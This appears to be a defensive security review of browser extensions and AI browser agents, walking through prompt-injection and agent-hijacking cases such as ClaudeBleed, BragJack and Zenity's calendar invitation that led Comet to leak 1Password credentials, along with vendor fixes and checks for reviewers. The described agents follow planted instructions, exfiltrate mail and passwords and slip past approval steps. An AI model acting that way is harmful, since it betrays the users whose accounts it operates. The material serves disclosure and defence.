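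The largest of the five was a tool for copying text from pages that block it. When the malicious code arrived, the Chrome version had about 70,000 users and the Edge version about 10,000. The extension first removed the header that tells the browser which scripts to refuse, then inserted code from the attackers' server into the pages users visited. Socket found 16 malicious modules in one extension. One recorded what users typed into password, email and text fields on any site, and others collected cookies and tokens from signed-in accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. Smith points out in *Superior* that the 80,000 users could have been affected but are not confirmed victims. Socket has a commercial interest in the subject. The next day, it launched a product that monitors Edge extensions, which Tuckner (2026) announced in *Socket Now Protects the Microsoft Edge Extension Ecosystem*.

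A new owner may also ask for more access. QuickLens, which had about 7,000 users, changed owners in February 2026. Briefly's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* reports that an update then added permissions to watch and modify network requests, and the extension began removing security headers from every page. Chrome asks the user to approve an update's new permissions, and disables the extension until they agree, only if those permissions trigger a new warning. These two carry no warning beyond the one for site access, so a user who had already allowed all sites might see no prompt. monxresearch-sec describes a similar change in ShotBird, a Featured extension that began capturing form data after an apparent transfer of ownership.

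### Imitations of AI tools

Some extensions are hostile from the start. In January 2026, OX Security reported two Chrome extensions that imitated a legitimate AI assistant and had about 900,000 users between them. Every 30 minutes, they sent users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all open tabs to an outside server. Users had agreed to share what the extensions described as anonymous analytics.

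A separate group of fake assistants, with more than 260,000 users, displayed pages from the attackers' server inside the extension, so the attackers could change what users saw without a new store review. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* links these extensions to attempts to steal business data, browsing history and credentials.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 18 high-risk extensions that posed as AI productivity tools. One that promised to write email replies sent the contents of the user's messages to an outside server. In the researchers' test, those messages included a one-time sign-in code. A translation extension downloaded rules at each startup for redirecting the user's web traffic, and its publisher could change those rules without updating the extension. Google either removed the extensions or warned their owners.

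One of the 18 claimed to let an AI control the browser. It connected to a remote server that could fill out forms, take screenshots and run code in the active tab. If the user had signed in to a bank in that tab, whoever ran the server could act in that session. The extension's permissions, including "debugger" and access to all sites, would be plausible for a real browser agent, so a reviewer who only compares permissions with the advertised purpose would probably approve it. Reviewers also need to check who publishes an extension and where it connects.

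### What the extensions took

| Case | How the hostile code arrived | Users | Sessions or passwords taken | AI conversations taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven, December 2024 | Stolen publishing access | About 400,000 | Sessions | None reported |
| ShadyPanda, from 2023 | Updates, then hourly downloads | 4.3 million | Some cookies; no passwords reported | None reported |
| Urban VPN and related extensions, from July 2025 | Update from the same publisher | Over 8 million | None reported | Yes |
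| AI-assistant imitations, January 2026 | Present at installation | About 900,000 | None reported | Yes |
| Superior, August 2026 | Updates to created or purchased extensions | About 80,000 for the largest | Both | None reported |

None of these reports describes an extension that took control of a user's AI agent. The fake browser-control tool came closest, but a remote operator gave the commands and the user had no real agent to hijack. The attackers already had enough access to take what they wanted directly, and several of the cases began before many people used browser agents. These reports are good evidence that extensions turn hostile, but separate tests are needed to determine whether an extension can command an agent.

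The stolen conversations matter more in a browser with an agent, because someone who asks ChatGPT to summarise their inbox may leave private mail in the chat. An extension that records conversations could then collect that mail without opening the mail site.

### How common the risk is

LayerX, which sells browser security, reported in 2025 that 99% of enterprise users had at least one browser extension, 52% had more than ten, and 53% had extensions with access to sensitive data such as cookies, passwords or page contents. These figures come from organisations that use its product, so they may not represent other workplaces or home users. Still, extensions are unlikely to be rare in offices, since employers often install some themselves.

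These figures measure how many people could be exposed, not how many have a hostile extension. The individual cases don't show that either, because researchers found them by looking for suspicious extensions rather than testing a random sample. Koi, for example, found Urban VPN by searching for extensions able to read AI conversations. Koi also argues that stores review extensions when developers submit them but don't monitor them after approval. That is a little too strong, since Google detected and removed the Chrome version of the largest Superior extension, though the Edge version was still serving malware when Socket published its report.

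### Extensions written by language models

An extension can also be dangerous because its developer made a mistake. More people can now create extensions by describing what they want to a language model, and they may check only that the result works. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) tested how often such extensions have security flaws.

The researchers wrote 140 descriptions of Chrome extensions, gave each to nine models up to 12 times, and told the models to make the extension work "correctly and securely". A program then looked for paths by which untrusted data could reach a sensitive browser function, or private data could reach an untrusted page or extension. They checked 200 of the program's results by hand and found no false alarms and two missed flaws. They did not try to exploit the flaws.

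| Type of extension | Descriptions | Highest rate for any model | Descriptions with a flawed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and identity | 6 | 83% | 5 |
| Cookie management | 9 | 78% | 7 |
| All types | 140 | 50% | 70 |

A description counted as vulnerable if any of its 12 attempts had a flaw, so the 83% isn't the chance that a single request produces a flawed extension. Across all 140 descriptions, GPT-4o produced 115 flawed extensions in 1,680 attempts, or about 7%, and DeepSeek-R1 produced 277, or about 16%. The descriptions came from real extensions with known vulnerabilities, which probably made the task harder than average. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better or fail in other ways.

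The most common flaw exposed private browser data, such as cookies, history or bookmarks. For example, GPT-4o wrote an extension for the US patent office's website that returned the user's sign-in cookie to any sender whose message reached it. Another extension in the same browser might then get the cookie without permission to read cookies. This is the confused deputy problem Hardy described, and neither extension has to be malicious when the user installs it. When Liu and colleagues gave specific instructions, such as to check where messages come from, the model produced a safer version. A company that uses a model to write its own extensions should give those instructions and still have someone check which senders each extension accepts.

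### Keeping, restricting or removing an extension

An extension can stay if the user needs it regularly, its permissions suit its purpose and its publisher is the one the reviewer approved. The reviewer then has to keep checking the list against the browser. Doing this once a month would catch most changes of publisher or permissions, but it could easily have missed the malicious version of the Cyberhaven extension, which lasted about a day.

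If the user needs an extension on only a few sites, they can limit it to those sites or to pages where they click its icon. A hostile update to a screenshot tool could then read the pages the user captures but not the mail in another tab. The icon option requires a click each time, and neither option suits an ad blocker, which has to work nearly everywhere. These limits also don't restrict permissions that apply to the whole browser, such as control of proxy settings. Organisations that manage Chrome can instead block extensions on named sites, such as webmail and banking, but the extensions then won't work there. For an extension that needs access to everything, a separate browser profile may be better.

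An organisation could also delay updates for a week or two, hoping someone else discovers a bad one first. That would have avoided the Cyberhaven attack. It would have done little against ShadyPanda, whose update went unreported for more than a year, and it would not stop an installed extension from fetching new code. Users would also wait longer for security fixes.

Users should first remove the extensions they no longer need, because they lose almost nothing by doing so. An unexplained change of publisher is also a good reason to remove an extension until someone has reviewed it again. Many sales of extensions are honest, so this rule will sometimes deprive people of a useful tool for no benefit.

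ModHeader is a harder case. Web developers use it to change request headers, which requires broad permissions. Cyber Security News' *Chrome Extension Used by 1.6 Million Users Silently Adds Data Exfiltration Capabilities* (2026) reports that researchers found dormant code in it that could collect and upload the names of sites users visited. The extension still worked as advertised, according to The Hacker News (2026), but Microsoft withdrew it on July 3 and Google followed a week later. Removing it could interrupt a developer's work, but other tools can edit headers, so there is little reason to keep one with hidden code for collecting data.

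A store may withdraw a hostile extension without removing it from every browser, so the user should uninstall it. This should happen before the user changes any passwords, since the extension might otherwise record the new ones. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* advises users to check that account sync doesn't reinstall it. Malwarebytes' *Millions of people spied on by malicious browser extensions in Chrome* recommends clearing all browsing data and warns that this signs the user out of many sites. Clearing cookies may not end a session that a thief has already copied, so the user should also choose "sign out of all devices" on important accounts.

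The number of passwords to change depends on what the extension could read. If it could only record form fields, the user can start with the passwords they typed or filled while it was installed. If it had access to all sites and the password manager signed in to its own website automatically, the extension may have been able to read the whole vault there. In the invented browser, that would mean changing up to 120 passwords, starting with the email account.

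## Checking whether an extension can command the agent

The hostile extensions in the store cases mostly stole data directly, but security researchers have built test extensions that give orders to an AI agent instead. These worked against Claude in Chrome, Comet, Microsoft Edge and Opera Neon. In Google Chrome, a test extension took over the panel that contains Gemini. These were all demonstrations, and they required the attacker's extension to be installed already, for instance through a malicious update to an extension the user trusted.

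The software that runs an agent can't observe who is at the keyboard, so it attributes an instruction to the user based on signals such as the text box that contains it, the address of the page that sent it, or a click on a button. An extension may be able to produce the same signals, so a reviewer needs to find out which ones the software accepts and which installed extensions could produce them.

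### Can an extension write in the prompt box?

The prompt box on ChatGPT's website is an ordinary part of the page, so a content script that runs there can write a question, submit it and read the answer. The server receives the question in the user's authenticated session and handles it as the user's own. LayerX described this weakness in July 2025 and named it "man in the prompt".

In its first demonstration, an extension opened ChatGPT in a background tab and asked it questions from the attacker's server. It sent the answers out and deleted the chat from the user's history. The second demonstration used the Gemini sidebar that Google adds to Gmail, Docs and other Workspace pages. That sidebar is also part of the page, and Gemini can search every email and file the user can open, including files shared by colleagues. An extension that works only on Gmail could therefore obtain documents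 from Drive. It could question Gemini even while the sidebar was closed.

LayerX says its extension needed no special permissions. That is true of the permissions list in the manifest, but an extension with an empty list can still run on ChatGPT's website. A different part of the manifest names the sites where a content script runs. Chrome counts those sites as site access, and a reviewer can see them under "Site access" in the extension's details. As LayerX points out, a tool that scores extensions by their permissions alone would rate such an extension as low risk. Chrome's store also carries apparently legitimate extensions that save prompts and insert them into ChatGPT's prompt box, such as Prompt Archer and PromptFolder, so the ability to insert prompts isn't a sign of malice.

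Websites can do little to stop extensions from tampering with a prompt box on a page, because browsers let content scripts change pages by design. An agent's developer can put the box outside the page. Claude in Chrome puts it in the extension's own side panel, where other extensions' content scripts can't run. But many products accept tasks in more than one place, and a protected panel doesn't help if the agent also accepts them through a website. The reviewer should list every box where the user can start a task, and then every extension with access to the pages that contain one.

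### Which addresses can send the agent instructions?

Claude in Chrome used messages from Anthropic's website to start practice tasks for new users. Until January 2026, it accepted these messages from claude.ai and all its subdomains.

One of those subdomains hosted puzzles from an outside supplier, Arkose Labs, that check whether a visitor is human. Koi Security found that an old version of a puzzle was still online and had a flaw that let any website run its own code at that address. A malicious page could load the puzzle invisibly and send Claude an instruction, which appeared in the side panel as a request from the user. The user only had to visit the page. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker obtained a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts.

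This attack didn't need a hostile extension, but it exploited the same mistaken trust that extensions later did. Anthropic had trusted every page on its subdomains, including code that another company wrote and an old version that apparently nobody was maintaining.

Koi reported the flaw on December 26, 2025. Anthropic confirmed it the next day and on January 15 changed the extension to accept messages only from the exact address claude.ai. Arkose Labs fixed the puzzle on February 19, which also protected people with older versions of the extension. Koi published its account in March and advised users to check that they had version 1.0.41 or later.

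For an agent that runs as an extension, a reviewer can find the permitted websites in the manifest, under externally_connectable. An asterisk before the site's name means every subdomain may connect. The extension's code may then reject some of those senders, as Claude in Chrome now does, so the manifest shows the widest possible access. An agent built into the browser may have no such file. If so, the reviewer will have to ask the vendor which addresses can send it commands.

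### Does the agent check which program sent the instruction?

The January fix limited Claude in Chrome to one address, but a web page can contain code from more than one source. On April 27, 2026, LayerX reported to Anthropic that any extension able to run a script on claude.ai could still send Claude instructions. The flaw, called ClaudeBleed, affected version 1.0.69, which Anthropic had released five days earlier.

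LayerX's test extension had an empty permissions list and one content script, which ran as part of the claude.ai page. When the script sent a message, the browser correctly reported that the message came from claude.ai. Claude in Chrome treated the message as if Anthropic's own code had sent it, and passed on the instruction it contained. LayerX's extension used the same type of message that Koi had used four months earlier.

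LayerX used this access to do four things:

- share a restricted Google Drive file with an outsider
- send an email in the user's name
- copy source code from a private GitHub repository
- summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outsider and delete the sent message.

It also got past the approval steps and some of the restrictions that should have prevented such actions. The test extension couldn't read Claude's side panel, so the researchers checked whether an instruction had worked by looking for its effects, such as an email that arrived.

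These actions took place on Google's and GitHub's websites, which the test extension could not access on its own, so ClaudeBleed is a clear case of the confused deputy problem.

Anthropic replied on April 28 that someone had already reported the problem and that the next release would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. The earlier report supports the finding by LayerX, which sells browser security and might otherwise be the only source for it. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept the message path but asked for the user's approval in the side panel before Claude could open, interact with or summarise a page.

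Other extensions can't click in that panel, so the change helped users who kept the default setting, "Ask before acting", but not those who had chosen "Act without asking". LayerX reported that an attacker could avoid the new approvals even under the default setting. In its view, Anthropic had not fixed the underlying flaw, since the extension still trusted whatever came from claude.ai.

A reviewer should ask the vendor what the agent's software does when a second extension runs a script inside the trusted page. An answer that describes only the address check is not enough. The reviewer should also ask whether the agent accepts messages directly from other extensions.

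### Can a script click for the user?

Later in May, Anthropic stopped outside callers from writing their own instructions and limited them to nine tasks stored in the extension. Three were practice tasks, and three involved the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document with its comments, and calendar.

Clicking a certain button on claude.ai starts one of these tasks. The company Manifold Security found that another extension could use a script to create the button and click it. Browsers mark each click with a value called isTrusted, which is false when a script on the page produced the click. Claude in Chrome didn't check this value. According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold's proposed fix is a single line of code that rejects scripted clicks.

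The attacker in this case can choose a task but can't change its wording. The report doesn't describe a way for the attacker to receive what Claude reads, so the demonstrated harm is smaller than in ClaudeBleed. The harm could grow if one of the emails contained planted instructions, because the attacker could then decide when Claude read them. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with approvals on, and 9.6 for users who had chosen "Act without asking". It also found a weakness in how the side panel sets its permission mode, though only the extension itself could reach it.

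Manifold reported both problems on May 21. Anthropic closed the report about clicks because the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the cause. It said the ClaudeBleed report "remains open pending a complete fix". Before June 9, Anthropic marked an internal report on that fix as resolved. The Hacker News then unpacked version 1.0.80, which Anthropic released on July 7, and found that the extension still accepted scripted clicks. This finding is better supported than most of its kind because a second party examined the code. The Hacker News found no patch as of July 14.

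| Version of Claude in Chrome | Date | Change | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.41 | January 2026 | Accepts messages only from the exact address claude.ai | Send any instruction through another extension's script on that page |
| 1.0.70 | May 6, 2026 | Asks for approval before privileged actions | Send any instruction, and sometimes avoid the approval |
| 1.0.72 | By May 21, 2026 | Limits outside requests to nine tasks | Start one of the nine with a scripted click |
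| 1.0.80 | July 7, 2026 | None to the handling of clicks | The same |

Anthropic has since moved the extension out of beta. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says that a classifier now approves actions it judges safe, unless the user switches this off. With this setting on, users may no longer see the approval box before a forged task reads their mail. The classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. But if the extension has recorded a forged task as the user's request, reading the mail would presumably match it.

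The announcement reports that almost no attacks succeeded against recent models with the new safeguards. Those tests covered instructions hidden in web content, and the announcement doesn't mention instructions sent by other extensions, so its figures don't show that Anthropic has closed the ClaudeBleed route. Until someone has checked the installed version for it, users should assume that any extension with access to claude.ai can start a task.

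### Can an extension change the agent's panel?

Some agents have a panel that is built into the browser but displays a page from the vendor's website. Chrome's Gemini panel, for example, loads one from gemini.google.com. Unit 42 found that an extension could alter this page inside the panel by using declarativeNetRequest, a permission that lets extensions set rules for network requests. Google tracks the flaw as CVE-2026-0628.

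Extensions are allowed to change the same page in an ordinary tab, but they gain little there because the page has only a website's powers. Inside the Gemini panel, Chrome lets the page take screenshots, read local files and use the camera and microphone so that Gemini can help the user. An extension that put its own code into the panel received those powers too. In Unit 42's tests, such code started the camera and microphone without asking, opened local files and directories, and took screenshots of any tab showing an HTTPS site. It could also display a false sign-in form in a part of the browser that users have good reason to trust. The user only had to open the panel.

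Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on October 23, 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix in Chrome version 143.0.7499.192 in early January 2026. The fix makes the flaw hard to dispute, even though Unit 42's parent company sells a browser that it says prevents such attacks.

Gal Weizman, who discovered the flaw while at Unit 42, according to The Hacker News, later extended the idea to other products while at Forever Security. He published the combined work in September 2026 as BragJack. The Chrome part is CVE-2026-0628, which Google had already fixed, and the other four parts are new. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each assistant has a browser component that can see or do things and accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. The test extension took over that page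 and sent the commands itself.

It needed two permissions, one to change web pages and the other to supply network rules. The results differed a good deal between products.

| Product | Could the extension drive the agent? | Could it read local files? | Other access | Reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | Camera, microphone, screenshots, profile data | Version 143.0.7499.192, January 2026 |
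| Comet | Yes | Yes | Screenshots, profile data, browsing history | None reported |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | No | None listed | Version 150.0.4078.48, July 2, 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | None listed | None reported |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | None listed | None reported |

The Chrome flaw was rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity and the Edge one, CVE-2026-55945, only 4.2. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE number and rest on Forever Security's own account. All five vendors paid the researchers, from $600 for Claude to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet. A payment suggests that the vendor accepted the report but doesn't show that the vendor fixed the product. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, mentions patches only from Google and Microsoft.

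An ad blocker normally holds both of the permissions that BragJack needed. An extension with that much access usually gains little by commanding an agent. But no ordinary extension can turn on the camera without asking or browse the user's files, so the Chrome and Comet attacks gave even a very powerful extension new abilities.

To check for this weakness, a reviewer should find out whether the panel loads a page from a website and whether other extensions' scripts and network rules apply to that page. In Chrome and Edge, the version number shows whether the browser has the known fix. For the other products, the reviewer needs to run a test or get a written answer from the vendor.

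### What can the browser's own extensions do?

Browser makers sometimes build features as extensions that come with the browser. These may have powers that the maker denies to extensions from a store, and users may not see them on the extensions page. Perplexity's Comet browser had two such hidden extensions when SquareX, a browser security company, examined it in November 2025. SquareX reported that one of them could use a special Comet function to start programs on the user's computer. In its demonstration, an extension that imitated one of the two reached the other through a Perplexity web page and used it to start ransomware on a test machine.

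Perplexity rejected the finding, saying that the user would have to switch on developer mode and install the imitation by hand, and that Comet asked for consent before setting up a connection to a local program. The first objection has some merit, since an attacker who could persuade someone to do all that could probably persuade them to run a harmful program directly. But SquareX argued that an attacker could also have reached the function through a flaw in Perplexity's website, and Koi's finding about the puzzle on claude.ai shows that such flaws occur. SquareX said that an update to Comet later disabled the function.

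A reviewer should add the browser's built-in extensions to the inventory, even if the user can't remove them. The vendor should be able to say which web pages can call these extensions and whether any of the extensions' functions reach files or programs outside the browser.

### Can a website sign-in command the computer?

An agent that takes orders through a website may carry them out somewhere else. Claude Dispatch, for example, let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an app that can run commands on a computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman reported in November 2026 that any extension able to control claude.ai could send such tasks too. His test extension had Claude Desktop install a package that opened the calculator, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker can run code. Claude hesitated and asked for approval, but the extension got past both obstacles.

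Claude Desktop could be on a different computer from the extension, as long as both used the same Claude account. Suppose someone signs in to Claude Desktop on a work laptop with their personal account, and a coupon finder extension on their home computer becomes malicious. The coupon finder could then run commands on the laptop even if the employer had approved every extension there, so checking only the laptop's browser would miss this route.

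Weizman calls the general technique prompt forcing. Unlike in indirect prompt injection, where the model may be able to detect that an instruction came from a web page, the instruction arrives through the user's own channel, so the model can't tell from its source that anything is wrong. Training a model to distrust web content is therefore unlikely to help much. Software outside the model has to establish who sent the instruction.

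Anthropic accepted the report in May 2026 and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman says the same attack works on Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, which also let a website direct an agent on a computer. Some people will accept this risk so they can start work from a phone. Anyone who reviews such a setup should at least list every device where an agent accepts tasks from the same account, and treat the least protected browser on that account as a way into all of them.

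### Comparing the repairs

Most of these attacks depend on a false sender. Checking the sender works well between two extensions, because Chrome gives the receiver the sender's identifier and another extension can't forge it, so an agent can accept a short list of known identifiers and refuse the rest. LayerX recommended that Anthropic do this instead of trusting a site address. This check would have stopped ClaudeBleed, but the claude.ai website could no longer start tasks itself, because it has no extension identifier.

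LayerX's other suggestion was for the page to sign its messages. A signature proves that the sender has a certain secret key. But the page would need either the key or a way to request a signature, and a hostile script running inside the page, as ClaudeBleed's did, could probably use the same thing. Signing would still stop a sender outside the page.

Sender authentication can identify the program that delivered an instruction, but it also can't confirm that the user wanted the instruction if another program can influence the sender. In the Manifold finding, the last message of the attack came from Claude's own content script, a genuine sender over a protected channel such as the one 1Password uses, although the script had accepted a false click as real.

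Narrowing the channel often helps more. Anthropic first reduced the number of addresses that could connect, then the number of tasks they could request, and each step removed a large part of the danger. Removing the channel would have eliminated the rest. That appears to be a small loss for practice tasks, which a new user could start from the side panel, but it would be a much larger one for a product like Dispatch, which exists to receive instructions from elsewhere.

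Requiring the user's approval can limit the damage when a false instruction gets through. LayerX recommends that each approval cover one specific action and work only once. If the user agrees to share a holiday photo with a sister, the agent can't use that approval to share a contract with a stranger. The request also has to appear where other extensions can't click on it or change its wording. Even then, approval won't protect users who switch it off or agree without reading, and they are more likely to do either if the agent asks about every click.

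A browser shields the agent's panel by ignoring other extensions' scripts and rules when it loads the agent's page there. If the panel is part of the browser, only the browser maker can do this. If the agent runs as an extension, its maker can pack the panel's files inside the extension, where other extensions' content scripts can't run. Neither measure protects the vendor's website in an ordinary tab, so the website should not be able to send commands that only the panel needs to send.

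| Repair | Attack it would stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accept one exact address | The attack through the puzzle on claude.ai | Scripts that other extensions run at that address |
| Accept only known extension identifiers | ClaudeBleed | False input to a genuine sender |
| Offer a fixed list of tasks | Instructions in the attacker's own words | Unwanted starts of the listed tasks |
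| Reject scripted clicks | The Manifold attack | A real click on a button that a script has moved under the pointer |
| Require approval for each action | Unattended sharing or sending | Modes without approval, and careless users |
| Shield the panel | CVE-2026-0628 | Prompt boxes in ordinary tabs |

### Applying the checks to the invented browser

The earlier count of 1,800 routes assumed that all ten extensions could command the agent. Suppose the reviewer now finds that the agent accepts instructions from one web address but not directly from other extensions. Four of the ten extensions have access to all sites, so they can run scripts at that address. Of the other six, only a tool for saving prompts can access that address. Five extensions might therefore be able to command the agent, and the number of routes falls to (5 + 5) × 120 = 1,200.

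The prompt tool deserves attention first. Without the agent it could read one website, but with the agent and an unlocked vault it may reach 120 accounts. If the user removes it, they lose a small convenience and close 120 routes. The four extensions with access to all sites account for another 480 routes. An organisation that manages Chrome can keep these extensions but block them at the agent's address, with an exception for the agent's own extension. After both changes, the 600 routes that start from text written by an outsider would remain. The four extensions could also still read the user's signed-in accounts without the agent.

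## Checking whether outside text can steer the agent into accounts and the password vault

The remaining 600 routes in the invented browser start from text written by outsiders, such as an email or a calendar invitation. An attack on Perplexity's Comet followed such a route from an invitation to a password in the user's 1Password vault. Zenity (2026), which sells security software for AI agents, announced the attack on March 3, 2026, four months after reporting it to Perplexity and 1Password.

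### From an invitation to a stolen password

In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password to let Comet users sign in to websites through the 1Password extension while the agent worked. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes what an outsider could do with that combination.

The attacker sent the victim an invitation with ordinary meeting details at the top and instructions much further down, where few people would scroll. The attack began when the victim asked Comet to deal with the meeting. Comet read the whole description and followed the attacker's steps as if they were part of accepting the invitation. It opened 1Password's website, where the unlocked extension signed it in automatically. It searched for a login, opened it and revealed the password. Then it loaded a page from the attacker's server, using a web address that contained the username and password.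 It returned to the calendar and reported that the task was complete. Comet did all this in the background, so the victim saw only the calendar.

Zenity Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim never clicks on anything harmful. The victim still has to give the agent a task involving the invitation, but people who use an agent to manage their calendar do that routinely.

| Stage | Component | What its designers meant to allow | What would have stopped the attack |
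|---|---|---|---|
| The invitation arrives | Calendar | Strangers can send invitations with free text | Showing only invitations from known senders |
| The user delegates the task | Comet's agent | The agent reads the full invitation and acts on it | A limit in the browser's code on which sites the task can use |
| The extension is unlocked | 1Password extension | The user works for up to eight hours without retyping the account password | Locking the extension before starting the agent |
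| The agent opens the vault | 1Password extension and website | An unlocked extension signs the user in | Blocking the agent on that site, or turning off automatic sign-in and requiring confirmation before autofill |
| The agent reveals a login | 1Password website | A signed-in user can view any saved password | Asking for a fingerprint or the account password first |
| The password leaves | Comet's agent | The agent can open any web address | Asking the user before data goes to an unfamiliar site |

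No component malfunctioned. 1Password's address check didn't help, because the agent read the password on the vault's own website, so the extension never had to fill it in. Likewise, keeping the agent away from a bank's site doesn't protect the bank password if the agent can open the vault.

The researchers call this merging of the user's request with the attacker's instructions "intent collision". Zenity Labs' companion article on local files, also titled *PerplexedBrowser*, explains how they developed such instructions. They set up an attacker's account and a victim's account, sent invitations from one to the other, and revised the text until it worked reliably with many ordinary requests. An attacker could rehearse the same way and then need only one attempt against the real target. The researchers don't report success rates, so their work shows that the attack was possible but not how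 often it would have succeeded.

### From one password to the whole account

Signing in to 1Password on a new device normally requires both the account password and the Secret Key, a code that the user's device generates and 1Password doesn't hold. A thief who learns only the account password therefore can't open the vault on another computer.

In a second demonstration, the agent obtained both. It opened the account settings and started a password change. The extension filled in the required current password, and the agent entered a new one that the attacker had chosen. 1Password then offered an Emergency Kit, a document that helps users recover their accounts. The agent took the email address and Secret Key from it and sent them to the attacker.

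The attacker could now sign in elsewhere and read the entire vault, while the owner no longer knew the account password. Multi-factor authentication would have blocked that sign-in by also requiring a code from the owner's phone or a similar proof. But the agent could still have changed the password, so the owner might have had to recover the account.

Single sign-on, in which employees open 1Password through their employer's identity system, would have stopped the attack slightly earlier. According to Zenity Labs, these employees can't reset their own password without an administrator's approval, so an agent acting for them can't either.

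Neither measure prevents the first theft. The user has already signed in and unlocked the vault, so nothing triggers another 1Password authentication prompt when the agent opens an item. The agent could also steal other logins during the same session.

Multi-factor authentication on the other accounts gives some protection, because a stolen shop password may be useless without the code the shop sends to the user's phone. But many people save recovery codes in their vault, and an agent that can read the password can read those too.

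### The dispute over responsibility

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 3, 2025 | Zenity Labs reports the attack to Perplexity and 1Password |
| November 24, 2025 | 1Password concludes that its product has no vulnerability but says the report will contribute to planned improvements |
| December 4, 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the problem and says it is working on a fix |
| January 30, 2026 | 1Password publishes an advisory and new security options |
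| February 13, 2026 | Perplexity introduces its changes |
| March 3, 2026 | Zenity announces the attack publicly |

Hall and Sen (2026) call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" in 1Password's *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*. They point out that nobody broke the vault's encryption or bypassed its sign-in. The agent did only what a signed-in user could have done. They add that the extension's address matching and lock still worked, and that the extension handles one item at a time and has no command to export the vault.

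Most of these limits apply to the extension, but the agent stole the password on the website, where address matching made no difference. The lack of an export command would only have slowed an agent that opened items one by one.

Zenity Labs agrees that this is not a flaw specific to 1Password, but it criticizes the company's default settings. 1Password had added a way to turn off automatic sign-in, but when the researchers published their article, automatic sign-in and the long unlocked period were still the defaults. People who installed Comet without reading the advisory were as exposed as before.

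Both companies can be right, since a product can work as promised and still be unsafe in the setup that many customers will have. 1Password's argument is weaker for Comet than it would be for an unfamiliar browser, because 1Password had agreed to work with Perplexity and knew that an agent would operate next to its extension. A stricter default everywhere would inconvenience many customers who don't use an agent, but 1Password could perhaps have turned automatic sign-in off only in browsers that have an agent.

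Perplexity trained its detection of planted instructions on this attack, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users and organisations block the agent on sites they choose. Zenity Labs considers the block the strongest of the three changes because it works regardless of how the model interprets what it reads. The block would have prevented the entire attack, but the user has to add each site by hand.

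Zenity wrote in its March announcement that Perplexity had dealt with the underlying problem in the browser before publication. In its technical article, however, Zenity wrote that full protection depended on settings that users had to change themselves. A reviewer therefore can't rely on Comet's version number and has to check the settings in both products.

### A block on local files that failed twice

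The companion attack began with the same kind of invitation but targeted files on the user's computer. Comet opened folders, read a file that contained credentials and sent out the file's contents in the address of a web page. Perplexity rated the problem critical and changed the browser's code so that the user could still open local files but the agent could not.

Perplexity issued this fix on January 23, 2026. Zenity Labs got around it within four days, and Perplexity released a second patch on February 11, which the researchers confirmed two days later. By August, they had got past the block again, according to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*. Zenity reported the new bypass to Perplexity but doesn't say whether a fix followed.

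Each patch closed the route the researchers had reported but left others open. A more thorough block would check what the browser is about to open, regardless of how the agent requests it. Even an incomplete block in code is better than instructing the model to avoid files, because an attacker has to find a specific gap, which the vendor can then close. Reviewers should test file access themselves and repeat the test after updates.

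### One email, and several accounts lost

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity's researchers presented attacks on five agents: Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that they had found about twenty problems in all. Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject, and had announced $125 million in new funding that week, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

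Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* details an attack on Claude that needed one email. The victim asked Claude to summarise recent messages, and the email contained hidden instructions to run some code. Claude in Chrome has a tool that runs code in any open page with the user's session. Its model refuses code that looks harmful, but it approved this code because the part it saw looked harmless. That part then fetched the rest from another server.

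The code sent the attacker a copy of the inbox while Claude produced the requested summary. In another version, the code gave the attacker access to every file in the victim's Google Drive. Changing the password doesn't undo file sharing, so anyone cleaning up after such an attack also has to check who can open their files.

The researchers then took over accounts on Slack, X and Claude's own website. They asked each service to send a sign-in or reset message to the victim's address, and the code in the victim's browser read it in Gmail and passed it on. This required only access to the mailbox, so it works even if the victim has no open session at the service and no password manager.

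Claude's "ask before acting" mode did not prevent the attack. The tool that ran the code didn't need site-specific approval from the user. The email also led Claude to include Google Drive in the plan it showed the user. A plan to read mail and help with Drive looks reasonable, and the user approved it without the attacker's influence on it being apparent.

### One agent asks another to buy something

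Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* rates OpenAI's Atlas as the best defended browser the researchers had tested. Atlas blocked access to local files, checked pages for planted instructions and asked for confirmation before sensitive steps. The researchers placed a comment below a post on X and waited for a user to ask Atlas for something ordinary, such as help signing up for the newsletter mentioned in the post. The comment sent Atlas to the researchers' page, and Atlas then messaged all of the user's WhatsApp contacts from the user's account.

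Four safeguards should have interrupted this. Two checked for suspicious content, one checked whether the user intended to act on a sensitive site, and one was an instruction to the model to ask before sending messages. All four depended on judging whether the activity looked legitimate, and the researchers could keep adjusting the page until it did. One of the content checks was also much weaker in languages other than English, so a reviewer should ask which languages a vendor has tested.

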